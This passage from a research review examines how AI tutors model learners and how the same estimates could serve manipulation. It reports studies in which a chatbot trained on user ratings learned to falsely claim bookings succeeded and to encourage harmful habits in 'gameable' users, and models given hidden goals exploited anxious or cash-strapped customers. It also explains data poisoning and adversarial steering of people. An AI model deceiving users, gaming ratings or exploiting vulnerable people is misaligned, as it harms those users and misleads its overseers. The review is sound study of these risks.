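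In one study, people tried to work out why devices had broken down. They then watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been from moment to moment. Those whose confusion peaked and then fell did better on a later test than those whose confusion kept slowly rising.

D'Mello and Graesser also confused people on purpose, in experiments that UPI (2012) reported. Participants discussed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other. The confusion helped participants learn the ideas and apply them to new problems, as long as they eventually resolved it. A tutor that copied this method would need to be careful, because one of the characters has to say something false.

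The evidence from ordinary use is less consistent. Karumbaiah and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?*, reviewed 39 papers and found that only engagement was consistently related to outcomes, while results for confusion, frustration and boredom were mixed. The predicted shift from confusion to frustration is also doubtful. Across a dozen datasets from the United States and the Philippines, it occurred less often than would be expected by chance. However, those figures cover all confusion, including the brief kind that should be harmless according to the model.

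In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) studied 122 players of the game Crystal Island. Responding to confusion in useful ways, such as organising findings or testing a hypothesis, was associated with better learning and motivation, while wandering aimlessly was associated with lower knowledge and motivation. They also describe earlier research on the game in which confused students learned more if they stayed on task, while frustrated students seemed to do better after a break. A tutor that mixed up the two states could therefore suggest a break to a student who would learn more by continuing, or the reverse.

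Motivation also affects how long a student can tolerate being confused. *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* describes a theory in which confusion becomes intolerable sooner when the student sees little value in the task. Confidence helps them persist, but not indefinitely.

### Signs of low motivation

Some detectors skip emotions and look for behaviour that suggests a student has stopped trying. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) uses simple rules. It counts a student as gaming the system if they do any of the following:

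- give a wrong answer in under two seconds
- go straight to the hint that reveals the answer
- use at least three hints within five steps, with response times below 30 seconds

The same study also looks for wheel-spinning, in which a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it. One sign is more than ten attempts at a skill without three correct answers in a row. A wheel-spinning student may be trying hard, so a tutor should respond differently than it would to gaming. A detection rule that works on one platform may not work on another. The study's rule found no wheel-spinning in the samples from Eedi and from ASSISTments' 2012–13 data, perhaps because few students there got enough consecutive questions on one skill.

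Liu and colleagues likewise describe many gaming detectors as reliable but say it is still difficult to get them to work on new samples. One reason is that gaming depends heavily on the software. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) says the software's design appears to influence gaming more than students' characteristics do. A high gaming score therefore doesn't prove that a student has a lazy or impatient personality.

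The scores can still carry information about a student's future. Researchers have used gaming to predict grades and dropout, and *Coasting Through Class* (2026) cites a finding that students who later chose fields outside science and technology had gamed their tutoring software substantially more. Such predictions could be useful to someone choosing whom to target, even though these findings don't show that gaming caused those choices.

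Students can now avoid effort by pasting in answers from a chatbot. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) proposes a tutor that detects large pastes and sudden jumps in the quality of a student's work, then asks the student to explain their reasoning. The tutor would also build a long-term profile of the student, who might be allowed to see it. It has not been tested. Such a profile would interest a company selling shortcuts, because it would record which students tend to take them.

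Interests and goals are much easier to collect, since the tutor can ask. In *Designing AI Tutors for Interest-Based Learning*, Kulkarni and Chu (2026) told 14 human tutors about a student's hobby and gave them 50 minutes to plan a lesson around it. The tutors used the hobby to build rapport in 12 of the 14 sessions and to introduce a concept in 12. One tutor compared gas escaping from a container to peasants leaving a fictional kingdom. Students said the hobby made lessons more casual and kept them interested, but the study had no comparison group taught without it.

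Kulkarni and Chu recommend that AI tutors ask students about their hobbies at the start of a session and reuse the details later in it. Those details would probably be more accurate than anything an affect detector could infer, because the student supplied them. If the tutor kept them, they would also help a persuader choose an example or offer that the student cares about, which a boredom score can't do.

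### What a language model can infer from conversation

A chat tutor can look for confusion in what the student writes. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label confusion in 16,851 exchanges from a university AI course. The study counted a student as confused only if they repeated a question, rephrased the same confusion or made the same error again. These behaviours are much easier to spot than a feeling, but this definition would miss a confused student who closed the window without writing anything more.

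The model detected 1,718 cases of confusion. Students were more likely to show understanding in their next message if the tutor had given an analogy, comparison or example. Sympathetic or encouraging language made no detectable difference. The study was observational, so it can't show what caused the improvement, but it gives little reason to think a tutor needs to offer sympathy or encouragement whenever it detects confusion.

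Working out why a student is stuck takes more interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models 100 excerpts from real maths tutoring sessions. The models had to label each excerpt with one of five kinds of difficulty, such as uncertainty or a conceptual gap, or as not having enough information. Their agreement with the final human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. Two trained people had reached only 0.59 with each other before discussing their disagreements, so the task is hard for humans too.

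The models agreed with each other much more, at 0.76 to 0.78, partly because they shared a tendency to diagnose conceptual gaps that the human raters did not see. A company that used one model to check another's reading of a student would be overconfident. Giving a newer model far more room to reason did not help either.

*Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) combined the emotion scores that several models gave students learning to program. The researchers call these scores proxies, prohibit their use in high-stakes decisions without human review, and promise that any deployed version will have a visible indicator and a way to opt out.

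A language model can also encode information about the user without anybody asking it to. As it processes a conversation, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the user from those numbers. If the probe works on new conversations, the numbers contain information about that fact, even if the product has no field for recording it.

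Yida Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with a chat version of Llama 2, using probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then altered the model's internal numbers to make it treat the user as older or wealthier, for example, and its answers changed. This second step matters because a probe might pick up information that the model never uses. Llama 2 is now old, and the researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations, so the work is better evidence that such user models exist than of how accurate they are for real students.

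*Theory of Mind and Application in Educational Context* (Farhana, Zainab and colleagues, 2026) adds emotional states, health conditions and life circumstances to the list of things language models can infer from interactions. It cites research in which users worried less about inference itself than about inferences that misrepresented them or reached someone unexpected. Deleting a stored profile would leave a model with less information, but the model could still make new inferences in the next conversation.

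Data that contains no conversation can also reveal personal traits. Research by Rakibul Hasan, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, found that click patterns on learning platforms can reveal age, gender or learning differences, according to the university. How worrying this is depends on how common the trait is and how accurate the guesses are, but the university's account doesn't give their accuracy. Guessing gender correctly 60% of the time would be only slightly better than a coin toss, and a modest signal for a rare learning difference would mostly produce false alarms. Hasan is developing ways to alter student data so that it still predicts who needs academic help but no longer reveals gender or health.

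### Whether a weak signal is worth exploiting

A reasonable objection is that emotion inference is too unreliable to be dangerous. Detectors make many mistakes, and two detectors built for the same emotion may barely agree. Adak and colleagues add that states like confusion and engagement are harder to infer and to keep stable than mastery of a skill. Someone trying to manipulate a particular student at a particular moment would probably do better to ask the student how the lesson was going than to rely on a detector.

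As with predicted answers, errors matter less to a seller who sends a million messages. Suppose students are confused 13% of the time, as in the MATHia observations. A detector with an AUC of about 0.65 might flag 40% of the confused moments and 21% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, it would correctly flag 52 and wrongly flag 183. Only 22% of its flags would be right, compared with 13% if it flagged moments at random.

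Now suppose that an offer of paid help sells to 3% of confused students and 1% of everyone else. These are invented figures, chosen to show the arithmetic:

| One million offers sent | Share of recipients who are confused | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| At random moments | 13% | 12,600 |
| At flagged moments | 22% | 14,400 |

The detector would be wrong almost four times out of five and would still bring in about 1,800 extra sales, an increase of 14%. For each student who received an offer, the chance of buying would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

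The weak point in this reply is the assumption that confused students are three times as likely to buy. If confusion did not affect sales, even a perfect detector would not help the seller, and if the offers irritated confused students, targeting them would lose money. The studies of affect detectors measured how well the detectors match labels, not how students in each state respond to persuasion.

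A seller could also avoid defining emotions altogether by training a classifier on purchases instead of observers' labels. The classifier would learn which patterns of clicks and pauses tend to come before a purchase. The seller would not need to know whether the student was bored, confused or frustrated, so the disagreement between students and observers would not matter.

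## How the same estimates can serve teaching or steering

A tutoring program that has estimated what a student knows still has to choose what to do next. If the student seems shaky on percentages, one program might set an easier problem and another might advertise a paid course. Both could start from the same estimate, but they have different objectives and so different policies, where a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action.

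### Tutoring as a decision problem

Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2011), in *Faster teaching by POMDP planning*, treated teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for acting on incomplete information. For a tutor, it has these parts:

- The hidden state is what the student currently knows.
- The actions are the things the tutor can do, such as setting a problem or showing an example.
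- The observations are what the tutor can record afterwards, such as a wrong answer or a long pause.
- The transition rule gives the effect of each action on the student's knowledge.
- The objective gives each step a score, and the tutor tries to make the total as large as possible.

The tutor keeps a probability for each state the student might be in and updates them after every observation, as Bayesian knowledge tracing does with its two states. The framework adds planning, so the tutor may ask a question that teaches very little if the answer will show what to teach next.

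*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016) reports that this kind of planning helped people learn faster than a baseline did in two concept-learning tasks. But the mathematics works with any objective, not only learning.

### The Taipei trial

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used this framework in a five-month Python course for 1,047 students from ten high schools in Taipei (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All the students had the same video lectures and the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give away answers. Half the students, chosen at random, got a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

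Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing would have worked badly here because right and wrong answers carried little information. Students rarely got their code right the first time, and they kept resubmitting it until it ran. The researchers instead had a language model count each student's serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed a typo or changed the spacing. The learner model used these counts to estimate how many attempts the student needed at the start, how few they would eventually need, and how quickly they were improving. Before each problem, the algorithm simulated 50 possible futures for each difficulty level and picked the level with the best average score.

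At the end, students took a written exam without AI. Those with the adaptive sequence scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher, or 3.6 points above the other group's average of 31.8. The difference was 0.215 standard deviations among beginners and almost nothing (0.008) among students who already knew some Python.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, reported that the adaptive group spent about an hour per module and the other group half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra time and effort. Their analysis is weaker evidence than the exam result because the researchers did not randomly assign how long students worked.

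The main result is also somewhat fragile. The researchers analysed 770 students, excluding those who missed the exam, a group flagged for cheating and 154 final-year students whose adaptive sequence started late. When the final-year students are included, the gain falls to about 0.11 and is no longer statistically significant. All the students volunteered, and many were highly motivated. Chung and colleagues say the gain could equal six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

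Still, this is a good example of what a detailed learner model can do for students. It also shows why a tutor needs an outside test such as the exam, since an app that kept students busy without teaching them anything could produce the same increase in minutes.

### Changing the objective

The algorithm from the trial can show what happens when the objective changes and the learner model does not. It describes a student by their effort, meaning the number of serious attempts they would need on a standard problem. After each problem, effort falls towards the student's personal minimum:

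new effort = minimum + (old effort − minimum) × exp(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), so the formula assumes that harder problems teach more. The objective gives the algorithm 1 point for matching difficulty exactly to the student's progress and subtracts 0.25 for each level of mismatch.

Take an invented student who starts at five attempts, has a minimum of one and learns at a speed of 0.3, the middle of the range the researchers allowed. Here are the best first five problems under their objective and under two alternatives:

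| Objective | Best sequence | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Match difficulty to progress | Easy, easy, medium, hard, very hard | 17 |
| Get as many attempts as possible | Very hard every time | 24 |
| Get as few attempts as possible | Easy every time | 11 |

A company that wanted students to stay longer might reward attempts, while one that wanted them to feel successful might penalise failed attempts. Real students would probably soon give up on very hard problems, but the formula cannot represent that.

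Even the researchers' own objective can reward a bad policy. By the formula above, giving this student very hard problems from the start would earn 93% of the maximum score over 15 problems, because the student would soon count as ready for them. When Chung and colleagues trained a neural network on the same reward for comparison, it learned to choose the hardest level every time, and they had to strengthen the penalty for starting with problems that were too hard.

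A seller could keep the Taipei system's learner model but would have to give the system a new objective. The system can only choose difficulty levels, so the seller would also have to add another action, such as offering paid help, and find out how a student's state affects the chance of a sale.

### Teaching and data poisoning

The mathematics of good teaching also describes a kind of attack. In machine teaching, a teacher knows what the learner should conclude and looks for the examples that will produce that conclusion. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the general problem as choosing examples to minimise

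teaching risk + η × teaching cost

Teaching risk measures how far the learner ends up from the teacher's target, and teaching cost might be the number of examples. The weight η sets how much the cost matters. To solve the problem, the teacher needs to predict what the learner will conclude from any set of examples.

Choosing examples well can greatly reduce how many a learner needs. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 that separates two categories, to within 0.001. It would need about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it could choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the point needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

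In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a program learns from. For instance, a spammer might send specially designed emails to a spam filter that keeps adapting, until the filter lets certain spam through. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a special case of machine teaching, in which the attacker chooses what the program should learn and tries to keep the changes small, since large ones are easier to notice. A computer tutor faces the same kind of problem with a person as the learner.

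An accurate model of the learner can make even a false example useful. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and a cautious learner halves every number it receives. If the teacher shows it 1, the learner concludes 0.5, but if the teacher shows it 2, the learner gets the right answer. The same false example would lead a learner that divides by three to conclude two-thirds, and one that trusts the teacher completely to conclude 2. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who can give false examples a "lying teacher" and say that this may raise ethical questions in education. A human student taught this way might end up with a true belief, but the teacher would still have caused process harm.

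Banning false examples would not prevent misleading lessons. A finance tutor could tell only true stories about people who made money on shares, and a student who took these as typical would overestimate their own chances. Most research on machine teaching assumes that the learner, like this student, doesn't realise somebody selected the examples. A student who did realise could be more sceptical.

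An attacker may know exactly how a spam filter learns, but a tutor has only a rough model of how a person learns, so none of this shows that people are as easy to steer. Zhu and colleagues say that one challenge in applying machine teaching to education is finding accurate models of human learning.

### When a profile changes the best message

A classroom teacher has to use the same examples for everyone, even though students learn differently. Zhu and colleagues note that no single set of examples will generally teach the whole class perfectly, so the teacher might choose examples to suit the average student or the one who would do worst. A persuader without profiles of individual people has the same difficulty. How much a profile would help depends on how much people differ.

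Suppose a dishonest financial adviser has two misleading claims. One understates the cost of a loan by ignoring compound interest. The other says that shares which fell by 50% and then rose by 50% have recovered, when in fact they are still down by 25%. Each client has probably mastered the skill that exposes one claim (a mastery probability of 0.79) but not the skill that exposes the other (0.20). With the slip rate of 0.10 and guess rate of 0.20 from the fractions example, the chance that a client misses the error is

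mastery × 0.10 + (1 − mastery) × 0.80

A claim therefore gets past the client about 25% of the time if it depends on their stronger skill and 66% of the time if it depends on their weaker one. The adviser can use the same claim on everybody or use profiles to match the claim to each client:

| Clients | Best single claim | Matched claims | Added by the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are weak at compound interest, half at percentage changes | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
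| 90% are weak at the same skill | 62% | 66% | 4 points |

The profiles help only with clients for whom a different claim would work better. Here the improvement is 41 points for each such client, so the average gain across all clients is about 21 points if half of them are like this and about 4 points if a tenth are. The adviser therefore gains little from profiles when almost everyone has the same weakness.

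Less certain estimates would also reduce the benefit. With mastery probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the profiles would add only 7 points even if the clients were evenly split. The example also favors the adviser by assuming that anyone who misses the error accepts the claim.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of their tutor, which they scored from 0 to 1 on how well it matched difficulty to the student:

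| Version of the tutor | Score |
|---|---|
| Starts with a prediction for the individual student | 0.942 |
| Starts with the same estimate for everyone, based on earlier students | 0.926 |
| Starts with no data from earlier students | 0.843 |
| Fixed sequence from easy to hard | 0.578 |

The individual prediction added little because the tutor could quickly learn about a student from the student's work. The simulations used only ten test students and assumed that the learner model was correct. But if a persuasive system could learn about a person just as quickly from their responses, deleting old profiles would help less than people might expect.

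### Manipulation that emerges from training

A system can also learn to manipulate people when nobody has asked it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to get good ratings from simulated users, played by other language models that rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers took the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, trained Llama on both, and repeated the process.

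The chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they gave it worse ratings when it admitted the error.

The researchers then tested whether the chatbot would treat users differently. In therapy-style conversations, some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits such as gambling or drug use. The others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

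The word "gullible" may have made the gameable users too easy to identify, so another version used notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned even faster that the users who liked red were gameable. In a further version, half the users were gameable, but the chatbot could identify them only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The chatbot could therefore do some targeting without the notes, but the notes made it more accurate.

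The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harm in the therapy-style conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. For the booking conversations, the researchers used another model to remove harmful examples before training. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

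The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues designed the gameable users to reward bad behaviour, and acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. They argue that a few real users probably do reward bad advice, and that a few are enough to cause the problem. Similar problems appeared when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the study can't show what would happen over a term of tutoring.

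No published study appears to have repeated this training with real users. The closest later work on training, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), also used simulated users. It found that in therapy-related conversations, rewarding a chatbot for longer messages from users increased their distress and led them to dwell on their problems. Combining many signals into one reward avoided these effects.

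Companies already train chatbots to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes doing so for a chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where engagement rose over nine months. It lists as a remaining challenge better ways of detecting reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in unintended ways.

Other researchers have given models a harmful goal through instructions instead of training. *CogManip* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to use emotional control when its instructions included pushing the user towards a particular outcome. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, which might say, for example, that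 money was tight or that it was not an issue.

Across the nine open models, the hidden goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But the increase was 3.4 points smaller for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who said they did. This is somewhat reassuring about tutoring profiles, because tutors measure gaps in knowledge best.

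The results also varied greatly between models. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal, while for the newest Gemini model tested, the extra exploitation of anxious or cash-strapped customers was about 20 points. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, so their results don't show how many customers would have taken the advice.

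## Experiments that steered people with a model of their behaviour

The chatbots that learned to exploit gameable users did so only with simulated users, so those results don't show whether a program can practise on simulated people and then steer real ones. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a program can do this, at least in simple computer tasks. The paper reports three experiments with volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay.

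### Practising on a model of people

Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. The researchers recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and results.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network. The adversary tried different moves and learned to repeat the ones that pushed the network towards a chosen target.
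3. They tested the trained adversary on new people.

Training the adversary required far more interaction than volunteers could provide, so the researchers trained it on the network. Dezfouli and colleagues call the network a learner model, but "behaviour model" is a clearer name because the network predicts what people will do and does not estimate what they know.

Each task used one behaviour model for all participants. In two of the three tasks, the model also tracked each person's choices as they played, so the adversary could respond to what that person had just done. The adversary had no information about any participant before the session began.

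### Choosing between two squares

On each of 100 turns, participants picked the left or right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each turn, the adversary decided whether each square would pay out. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so neither was better overall. It aimed to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

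The behaviour model was built from the choices of 484 people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time on average, whereas equal rewards would suggest an even split. Against the behaviour model, the adversary had achieved a somewhat higher rate of 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may partly explain the gap.

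Simulations showed how the adversary steered players towards the target. In one, it first rewarded the target turn after turn. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary put rewards on the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target less often, saving rewards for later with little effect on the player's choices, and briefly raised the rate if the player strayed. Another simulated player tended to alternate between the squares. After this player had tried the other square and found nothing, the adversary put a reward there just as the player was about to switch back.

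Every reward that participants saw was real. The adversary misled them only by controlling which rewards they found, much as a finance tutor could mislead a student with true stories about people who made money on shares.

### Lapses of attention

Another experiment showed participants 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, such as an orange circle, but not for the rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but kept them fairly spread out. If the rare shapes had all come together, people would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

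The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. This difference of about two errors in 350 turns is small, but Dezfouli and colleagues point out that such a simple task limited what the adversary could do.

This adversary exploited people's general tendency to get careless as a dull task goes on, and did not track individuals. An app could use the same knowledge to decide when to show an offer, without a profile of anyone.

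### Building trust and then exploiting it

The last experiment was a trust game, with the adversary as the participant's partner. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and chose how many to invest with the partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner then returned a share of the tripled amount, from nothing to all of it.

When its objective was to earn as much as possible, the adversary began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage them to invest more. In the last round it returned nothing. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner making random repayments.

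Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If a participant invested 10 units, this version received 30 and returned about 10, which left both players with 20. If a participant invested fewer than 5 units, no repayment could make the round equal, because the participant had already kept more than the partner received. The fair version therefore also made generous early repayments to build trust. In a test with 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish version or random repayments.

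The fair and selfish versions used the same behaviour model with different objectives. The formula from the Taipei trial could only illustrate a change of objective, whereas in this experiment the change affected what happened to real people.

### How accurate the model has to be

Q-learning is a simple rule that researchers often use to describe how people learn from rewards. It estimates how much reward each option gives and updates only the estimate for the option just tried, so unseen rewards on the other option have no effect. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to steer simulated players that followed this rule and another to steer the behaviour model based on people, then tested each adversary on the other kind of player. The table shows how often the simulated players chose the target.

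| | Players based on Q-learning | Players based on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained for Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Adversary trained for human data | 55.2% | 76.4% |

An adversary designed for the wrong kind of player lost most of its effect. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) found something similar in their simulations for *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A fixed sequence of rewards designed with the wrong model got Q-learning players to choose the target 53% of the time. That was slightly worse than the 55% from a common-sense sequence, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end.

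The mismatch in the swap was between people and an algorithm, not between different people. This shows that the adversary needed a model that behaved like a human being, but not that it needed a profile of the particular person it was trying to steer.

### A competition between models and intuition

Dan and Loewenstein's paper also announced a competition, using the same two-option task with 25 rewards on each side. Entrants could design their rewards with a mathematical model of choice or with psychological intuition. One track was for static schedules, fixed in advance and the same for everybody, and the other was for dynamic programs that could respond to each participant's choices.

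*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that mathematical models were the most successful way to shape behaviour. According to Technion UK (2025), the best reward schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the previous choice. This schedule beat others based on Q-learning, which suggests that a more accurate model helps with real people as well as simulated ones.

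*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), from the same competition, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It describes RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), a hand-written dynamic program that beat every other entry without a fitted model of choice. Its 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

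RaCaS relied on people's attraction to patterns. At first it rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, then every fourth, so participants could feel they were working out the rule. If they tried the other option, the pattern broke. RaCaS placed that option's rewards on turns when the target also had one, or at the end of the session.

The two papers probably differ because they cover different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an earlier version of the organisers' results that described the static track, while RaCaS competed in the dynamic one. Even the static result may have been close. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's static schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the static winner, but Technion UK describes CATIE's lead over intuition as significant.

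A persuader who understands people in general may not need a behaviour model. RaCaS did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary on almost the same task, although the two never competed directly. The adversary's advantage was that it found its tactics without anyone having to think of them.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how much it helps to adapt to each person. The best static schedules, which treated everybody alike, moved choices from an even split to about 64%. RaCaS, which reacted to each person, reached about 70%. So about 14 of the 20 points required no information about the individual. The other six may not all have come from tracking people, because RaCaS also used a different psychological idea.

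Participants lost very little money by being steered. Among those who played against RaCaS, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the others found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. People might be harder to steer if they stood to lose more.

### Altered explanations

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closer to tutoring because it used explanations to steer people. Participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI recommended an answer and showed how much each fact, such as age or education, had counted towards it.

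Li and Yin trained one behaviour model for each of four tasks, using 42 to 80 people per task. The models predicted people's decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. The researchers then made up new explanations using a program that started with a random score for each fact and adjusted the scores until the behaviour model predicted the decision they wanted. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's real recommendation, so that the explanation would seem to fit it.

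The harmful version was meant to bias people's decisions, for example by getting them to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones, according to one of Li and Yin's two measures of unfairness. The result in the fourth task was borderline. A helpful version made people's decisions more accurate in three tasks. In the other, people who saw ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

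Participants generally rated the altered explanations just as useful and transparent as the ordinary ones. The one exception in the harmful version was that people spotting toxic text trusted the AI less than those who saw one common type of ordinary explanation.

The study had no group that saw made-up explanations without the tuning, so some of the unfairness could have come from replacing real explanations with arbitrary ones. The improvements in accuracy are harder to explain this way, because arbitrary explanations are unlikely to help people make better decisions.

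Li and Yin tuned the explanations to how people typically react. As in the attention task, this didn't require a profile of each participant. A tutor with a learner model could in principle tune an explanation to what one student would fail to question, but it would be adjusting sentences instead of a column of scores.

### Predicting and detecting the steering

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that this kind of steering leaves in people's behaviour. They studied a two-option task and an attention task, using neural networks with only four units. In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar found that networks this small, with one to four units, often matched larger ones at predicting choices in six reward-learning tasks.

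Researchers can calculate the attractors of a network this small, which are the states it settles into if the same thing keeps happening, such as repeatedly choosing one option without a reward. In the two-option task, the attractor for unrewarded choices was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option, they correspond to choosing it about 44% and 75% of the time. Ordinary players would then drift slightly away from an option that had stopped giving rewards, while steered players would keep favouring it.

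George and colleagues also say they can predict who is susceptible before steering begins. The correlation between a person's initial attractor and their susceptibility was −0.60. About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options. The correlation accounts for roughly a third of the variation in susceptibility, so it could help someone choose a group to target, but predictions about individuals would often be wrong.

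Part of the correlation could also be a statistical artifact. Suppose susceptibility means how far a person's attractor moved, and everyone ended up at a random point unrelated to where they started. People who started low would still tend to rise more than people who started high. If the starting and final points varied equally, the correlation would be about −0.71, even though nobody's final point could be predicted. Predicting where new people end up, rather than how far they move, would be a stronger test.

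George and colleagues propose an audit based on the same calculation. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity log, calculate the attractor for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose attractor had drifted outside the normal range.

This would probably work better for judging a whole product than for judging what happened to one user. If an app steered none of its million users, and the normal range covered 95% of unsteered people, the auditor would still flag 50,000 users. A single flag would therefore be very weak evidence of steering, but if the auditor flagged 20% of an app's users, the app would deserve a closer look.

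Tutoring would make the flags harder to interpret, because a good tutor also changes how students respond to failure. A student who has learned to keep trying after a mistake might look like someone an app has trained to keep clicking. The auditor would need logs from honest tutors for comparison. A dishonest company could also run the calculation to find the users who are easiest to steer.

### Whether the results carry over to tutoring

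A tutor controls some of the same things the adversaries controlled, such as which problem comes next and when praise appears. Tutoring companies also have the logs needed to build behaviour models. Yang and colleagues have already used a similar method for a good purpose, training a chess tutor on a simulator based on real players.

A company might not need a behaviour model to influence people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) shows that a program can learn to do so from recordings of people working together. The program can combine parts of the behaviour in the recordings into strategies that nobody in them used. In the paper's example of a shared kitchen, a robot could work out that putting a plate next to someone might prompt them to serve the food.

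However, the tasks in these experiments were narrow. In the two-option task, participants made the same choice 100 times, had no reason to prefer either square, and had no source of information except the program. A student deciding whether to buy a course may already have an opinion, and can think for a week or ask a parent. Effects outside the laboratory also tend to be much smaller. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many nudge experiments in which the average effect was only 0.04 after allowing for unpublished results.

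Behaviour models are also least reliable where an adversary is most likely to use them. The adversary searches for sequences that strongly shift the model's behaviour, and people doing the task normally may never have encountered similar ones, so the model's predictions for them are partly guesswork. Dezfouli and colleagues limited this problem by keeping their networks very small, with between 3 and 10 units. In tutoring research, *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) similarly warns that teaching policies learned in simulation may fail with real students, and Adak and colleagues say that a tutor trained on one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator.

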